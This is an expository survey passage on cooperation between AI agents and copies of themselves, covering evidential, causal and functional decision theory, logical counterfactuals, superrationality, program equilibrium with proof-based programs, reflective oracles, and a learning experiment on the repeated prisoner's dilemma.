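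*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies agents that learn directly which actions bring high rewards. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. The agent's hypotheses are efficient procedures that recommend an option and predict its reward. A rational agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent does, until the results show that those predictions are too high.

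Such an agent can't do worse in the long run than it could guarantee by always choosing one action. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns at least −3. A hypothesis that pairs defecting with an estimated reward of −3 therefore never overestimates the reward, so the agent must average at least −3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, under which many outcomes are possible as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee alone.

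Mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 3, is one of these outcomes. Suppose both agents usually cooperate and happen to test defection in the same rare rounds. A hypothesis that promises 5 for defecting then earns −3 every time an agent tests it, and both agents reject it. Yet mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. The agents never calculate what defecting would earn if the other agent's action stayed the same. They know only what happened when they defected, and the other agent defected each time too.

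## What changes when the counterfactual changes

In almost all the equilibrium results so far, each player evaluates an action by assuming that everyone else's behaviour would stay the same. This causal counterfactual is hardest to defend when the other player is a copy of the one choosing.

### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma:

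| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

People copy software all the time, so an AI system may well have to play against a copy or near-copy of itself. Suppose two players run the same program with the same predictor and play this game once. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $4q + (1-q) = 3q + 1$, which is 1 more whatever $q$ is. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

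Better prediction doesn't change this. Dividing the payoffs by 4 puts them between 0 and 1, and defecting then always earns 0.25 more. If action 1 is defecting, the machine $E$ that a player asks its reflective oracle about outputs 1 with probability $(0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625$, so both players defect under every reflective oracle. If one of Kosoy's maximizers cooperated with probability $r$, it would gain $0.25r$ by switching to a program that always defects. Her Corollary 2 implies that this gain tends to zero as the problems grow, so $r$ does too. A thermalizer with accurate forecasts and a temperature of 0.1 still cooperates 15 percent of the time, but only because its choices are noisy.

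### Is it right to hold the copy's action fixed?

The argument for cooperating is that two deterministic copies with the same input give the same output, so one can't defect while the other cooperates. That leaves mutual cooperation, worth 3, and mutual defection, worth 1, so a player should cooperate.

The copies act separately, and neither action affects the other. According to the argument for defecting, a player should therefore defect, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does.

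Both sides can accept all the facts in both arguments, but they disagree about which outcomes a player should compare. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by the utility the player should expect given that it takes them, so it favours cooperating. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. Conitzer and Oesterheld write that philosophers have disputed which theory is right ever since Robert Nozick pointed out the conflict in 1969.

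EDT can recommend cooperating even when the other player isn't an exact copy. If the players' actions match with probability $m$, whichever action a player takes, cooperating earns $3m$ and defecting earns $m + 4(1-m) = 4 - 3m$, so EDT recommends cooperating when $m$ is above 2/3. But players running the same program don't always act alike. Kosoy's players draw their advice, coin flips and time indices independently. If two of them knew that each cooperated with probability 0.6, one player's action would carry no information about the other's, and EDT would recommend defecting too.

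Causal theorists have a strong reply to the argument for cooperating. A friend who could see the copy's move would advise the player to defect whatever that move was, and the player knows this in advance. Cooperating would be evidence that the copy cooperates too, but it wouldn't make the copy cooperate, just as leaving an umbrella at home doesn't keep the rain away.

Even in a deterministic world, where nothing could have gone differently, we can sensibly ask what would have happened if someone had taken another road. So the objection that a deterministic copy could not have acted differently from the player is also insufficient. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine overwriting one robot's output signal, which is physically possible and does not affect the other robot. If both robots were about to cooperate, changing one robot's signal to defect would give it 4 instead of 3.

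Defenders of EDT answer that cooperating copies end up richer than defecting ones. Causal theorists consider this comparison unfair, because the cooperators had more cooperative opponents, and a defector does better against any given opponent. Causal theorists can agree that a designer who writes one program for both copies should make it cooperate, since the designer's choice causes both actions. The two sides disagree about what a copy should do once it is already running.

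The causal reply is least convincing about what such a copy controls. The same computation produces its action and the other copy's, and nobody overwrites its output. If the player's choice is the physical event in one machine, the other copy's action stays fixed, but if the choice is the result of the computation, both actions vary together. The payoffs don't determine which description to use.

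Kosoy's theorems don't settle this either, but her existence theorem and Theorem 1 apply to any functions that meet the continuity condition, whether or not these functions hold the other players' actions fixed. For exact copies, we could define the value of cooperating as 3 and the value of defecting as 1, and maximizers would cooperate. It's much harder to define a suitable function for programs that are only similar.

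### Logical counterfactuals

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the choice as the result of a computation. According to Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, an agent using causal decision theory considers what would happen if it took a certain action, while an FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm had a certain output. Copies of an FDT agent share its algorithm, so they cooperate with each other. Against a program that always defects, an FDT agent defects too, because the program's action doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm.

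This requires a logical counterfactual, a statement about what would follow if a program had an output that it doesn't have. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that learns its own source code, takes action X, and later simulates the code, which outputs X. If the robot had taken action Y, the same code would have had to output Y. That is mathematically impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

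Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* considers one approach based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs. A graph can represent the algorithm as a common cause of both copies' actions, but someone has to decide which other programs count as running the same algorithm. An agent that searches for proofs may look for statements such as "if I cooperate, I get 3". If the agent defects, both that statement and "if I cooperate, I get 0" are true, because their shared condition is false.

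*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* tries to use logical inductors instead. It considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a second box, which holds a small sum. If the player learns by occasionally trying an action at random, the predictor can't foresee these trials. The contents of the closed box therefore don't depend on them, and taking both boxes always looks better. The post proposes trials that the predictor can foresee, but its author later added a note that the post has major flaws.

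Kosoy intended to follow the same route. In the comments on *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, she wrote that her next step was to adapt the results to a decision rule based on logical counterfactuals, in a way that would produce "metathreat equilibria". The name suggests equilibria in which players take into account how others would respond to their ways of playing. The plan needed both a definition of the counterfactual and an equilibrium theorem for agents that use it. In January 2016 she published a post called *Logical counterfactuals for random algorithms*, whose title mentions only the counterfactual. Her equilibrium theorems for maximizers and thermalizers all use the causal rule.

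### Superrationality and perfect prediction

Douglas Hofstadter proposed a simpler rule for symmetric games. Superrational players expect everyone to reason alike and make the same choice, so they pick the choice that is best if everyone makes it, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate.

This outcome also meets two criteria from Halpern and Pass that don't mention copies. Each player gets at least what it could guarantee by itself, and no player uses an action whose best outcome is worse than another action's worst outcome. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) proves that superrational play satisfies both. Cooperating meets the second criterion because it may earn 3, while defecting guarantees only 1. A causal theorist would object to both criteria because they compare actions without holding the opponent's behaviour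 fixed.

Most games aren't symmetric, so the players can't simply make the same choice. *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) addressed this problem shortly before Kosoy's work on causal agents. Christiano asked her whether the post's "thermodynamic equilibria" differed from proper equilibria, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium in which players make mistakes that lose them more much less often than mistakes that lose them less. Kosoy replied that games with infinitely many strategies were one important case. She referred him to a recent post, apparently the one on causal agents, whose thermalizers play games of that kind.

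The Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric games. The players are rational and know each other's strategies in every possible world. If a player had chosen differently, the others would have predicted that choice. The definition covers normal-form games without ties in which players don't randomize.

We find the equilibrium by removing every outcome that gives some player less than it can guarantee, then repeating the process with the remaining outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so we remove the two outcomes in which one player gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Cooperating now guarantees 3, so we remove mutual defection too.

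Fourny shows that a game has at most one such equilibrium and that it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Some games have none. In the game of Chicken used earlier, giving way guarantees 1, which removes the outcome in which both dare and get 0. Daring then guarantees 5, because the other player must give way. Each player now rejects any outcome worth less than 5 to it, which removes all the remaining outcomes, so the game has no such equilibrium.

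When players move in turn, the first player predicts the second's choice before it is made. Suppose a lender can keep its money, in which case both players get 1, or lend it to a borrower. The borrower can repay the loan, in which case both get 2, or keep the money, in which case the lender gets 0 and the borrower gets 3. In the usual analysis, the borrower would keep the money, so the lender doesn't lend.

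The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, which Fourny (2014) developed with Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy, gives a different answer. If the lender had predicted that the borrower would keep the money, the lender would not have made the loan, so the borrower can't keep the money if the lender predicts correctly. The borrower therefore repays, and both get 2. Dupuy had conjectured that an equilibrium based on such predictions always exists and is unique and Pareto-optimal. Fourny (2019) writes that this is true in games without ties in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves.

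The main objection is that the borrower already has the money when it chooses. Keeping it earns 3, and repaying can't cause a loan that has already been made. The theory assumes that the past prediction depends on the present choice, as do people who take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. It also requires predictions to be right even in worlds that don't occur. Optimal predictors can be wrong even about the actual world, so they can't provide this dependence in general.

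### Choosing programs instead of actions

Players can cooperate without giving up the causal counterfactual if their designers choose programs that read each other. In a program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, each designer submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between the designers, so each designer holds the other's program fixed, but that program's action may still depend on the code it reads.

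The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both designers submit it, each gets 3. A designer who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. But an extra space or a renamed variable ends cooperation, even if the program behaves the same way. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that programs serving different owners may need different code.

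They describe a more robust program by Oesterheld, which cooperates with probability 0.01 and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. Two such programs simulate each other, but every new simulation has a 1 percent chance of stopping immediately, so the chain contains 100 program runs on average. It always ends in cooperation. If the opponent cooperates with probability $r$, this program cooperates with probability $0.01 + 0.99r$, and the opponent earns

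$$3(0.01 + 0.99r) + 1 - r = 1.03 + 1.97r.$$

The opponent's designer therefore does best with $r = 1$.

A program can also look for a proof of what its opponent will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches all texts of up to $k$ characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can defect while DUPOC cooperates, so an opponent's designer can get at most 3. Two DUPOC programs are therefore in equilibrium if they cooperate.

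They cooperate when $k$ is large enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that a proof system can prove a statement C if it can prove "if C is provable, then C is true". Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. A short enough proof of C would make both programs cooperate, by the definition of DUPOC, so the condition of the theorem holds.

To see why the theorem works, let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then C." Suppose there is a proof of S. The system can check this proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof of C, so the programs cooperate. We have now shown that if S is provable, then C. This is S itself, so we have proved S, and C follows. Andrew Critch's resource-bounded version tracks the length of each step and shows that, for large enough $k$, the proof the programs need is within their limit.

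The same reasoning can lead to a bad result. A program called CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most $k$ characters long, that its opponent will defect. When $k$ is large, two copies of CUPOD each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than DUPOC. When $k$ is small, CUPOD is easy to exploit. Critch and colleagues point out that with a limit of 10 characters it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof doesn't fit. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

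These programs don't need identical code, but a limit on proof length is a weak limit on computing power. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, a program that searches every text of 1,000 characters for a proof could have to check $10^{2000}$ of them. Critch and colleagues use exhaustive search for simplicity and expect their results to apply to faster methods. They also say it is unclear whether existing logic is enough to build bounded versions of all the proof-based agents that others have designed for unlimited computing power.

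Program equilibrium does not determine which equilibrium the designers will reach, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that it does not address how an agent itself should reason, because the designers make all the rational choices before the programs run.

### Choosing a better reflective oracle

A reflective oracle leaves some outcomes open, and a cooperative oracle uses this freedom to give the players better ones. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then a fixed point, and some reflective oracle produces it. If both cooperate with probability $p$, each earns

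$$3p^2 + 4p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 2p,$$

so the oracle should choose $p = 1$.

When the definition checks whether another oracle would help a player without harming others, it counts only harm to the players that player depends on. If it counted harm to everyone, adding a jailer who wants two prisoners to do badly would make every outcome pass, because any improvement for the prisoners would harm the jailer. A player depends on others if its strategy or utility program may query the oracle about them, directly or through further programs. The jailer depends on the prisoners, but they don't depend on the jailer, so the jailer's losses don't rule out an improvement for them. A change of oracle must also leave unrelated games unchanged.

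Some oracle meets this standard for every finite group of players that depend only on one another. When infinitely many players depend on one another in a chain, the oracle may be only a limit of oracles that meet the standard. The proof handles groups one at a time, beginning with those whose players depend on nobody outside the group.

A better oracle doesn't help players who use the causal rule in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is their only fixed point. To cooperate, they need a different decision rule. One option is to match the opponent's probability of cooperating, but if the opponent cooperates with only 0.9 times the matching player's probability, mutual defection is again the only fixed point. A matching player also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, although defecting would earn more. Cooperative oracles solve part of the problem of choosing an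 equilibrium, but they don't determine which decision rule a player should use.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* brings evidential reasoning into the theory of learning. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, including themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. In a repeated game, each possible universe consists of a policy for every player, and within a universe the players act independently in each round. But an agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so if it thinks the other player may be a copy of itself, its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

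In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy must be a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about any link between its action and the others' simultaneous actions. Those beliefs must also agree with what actually happens. The approximate version allows the beliefs to be off by a total variation distance of up to ε.

If an agent always cooperates, probabilities conditional on its defecting are undefined, because calculating them would require dividing by zero. The definition avoids this by taking a limit. Suppose an agent believes that both players cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. Then for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, the agent believes that if it defects, the other player will too. If this still holds in the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 3, so mutual cooperation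 is an equilibrium.

Agents can also learn their way there. In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise thinks that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from this distribution defects for $k$ rounds against a defector. Two copies both do so with probability $m_k$, and two independent policies with probability $m_k^2$. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, a copy is therefore more likely than not if

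$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1+m_k}.$$

The agents defect until this holds and cooperate from then on. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m_k$ falling from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, they start cooperating after four rounds. If $\alpha$ is too small for the condition ever to hold, they defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. (The threshold fits payoffs for which mutual cooperation improves on mutual defection by as much as a player gains from defecting against a given opponent. In the table above the improvement is twice as large, so a one-third probability of facing a copy would be enough.)

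By the general theorem, agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth and never rule out an action come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium of the repeated game. If they also share the same beliefs, their play approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium, a stricter concept in which everyone uses one common distribution to judge what would follow from actions that nobody takes. If that distribution holds the other players' policies fixed, the embedded equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, the others are also held fixed when a player considers disobeying its recommendation, so it can't produce cooperation between twins.

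The paper argues that $\alpha$ should be large because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as much space to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. That's a reason to take the possibility of a copy seriously, but a causal theorist can accept a high $\alpha$ and still defect.

The agents also never test the belief that makes them cooperate, because while both cooperate, neither sees what happens when it defects. If a fault made one agent defect alone, it would receive the highest payoff in the game, an outcome it had considered very unlikely. The problem gets worse if the agents also have to learn their rewards. The paper proves that any set of deterministic policies can then be part of a subjective embedded equilibrium, because each agent may consider any other behaviour too dangerous to try.

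### Predictive equilibrium and an experiment

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) turns some of these ideas into a learning algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A neural network predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent simulates 15 rounds ahead with this network, favours actions that lead to higher predicted rewards, and retrains the network on the games it then plays.

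Its stable points closely resemble Kosoy's optimal predictor systems. In a predictive equilibrium, agents use their networks to choose actions, and each network predicts the resulting data as well as any network of the same design could. Such an equilibrium may not exist, because the best network can change abruptly as the data change. Weis and colleagues prove that one exists if agents can randomize among networks, much as Kosoy uses random advice. They also use Brouwer's theorem to show that there is a point where small adjustments to the networks no longer improve the predictions.

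If the predictions are perfect, the result is a subjective embedded equilibrium. But we can conclude little from this about untried actions. PPI multiplies the network's probability for each action by a factor that depends on the predicted reward, so an action with probability zero stays at zero however good it might be. A pair of networks is therefore stable if both correctly predict constant defection or both correctly predict constant cooperation.

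In the experiments, agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both agents received 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the other received −1. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against a simple program that cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities that depended on the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of opponent they had. Across 10 random seeds, PPI agents learned to cooperate with each other, and so did agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. When agents trained only against other learners, or received information that identified the opponent, they ended up defecting.

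Weis and colleagues attribute this to extortion. Training against varied opponents teaches an agent to adapt during a game, so another agent can steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. They froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning an average reward of about 0.9 with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. When two extortionate PPI agents then trained against each other, their attempts to steer each other led both to cooperate more. With A2C, this stage was unstable, and some pairs went back to defecting.

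Cooperation in a repeated game doesn't require evidential reasoning. An agent's action affects what its opponent does later, so a causal agent also has reason to cooperate. To test whether agents treat their own choice as evidence about what a copy will choose, an experiment would have to remove this influence, for example by having copies play a single round with no later consequences.
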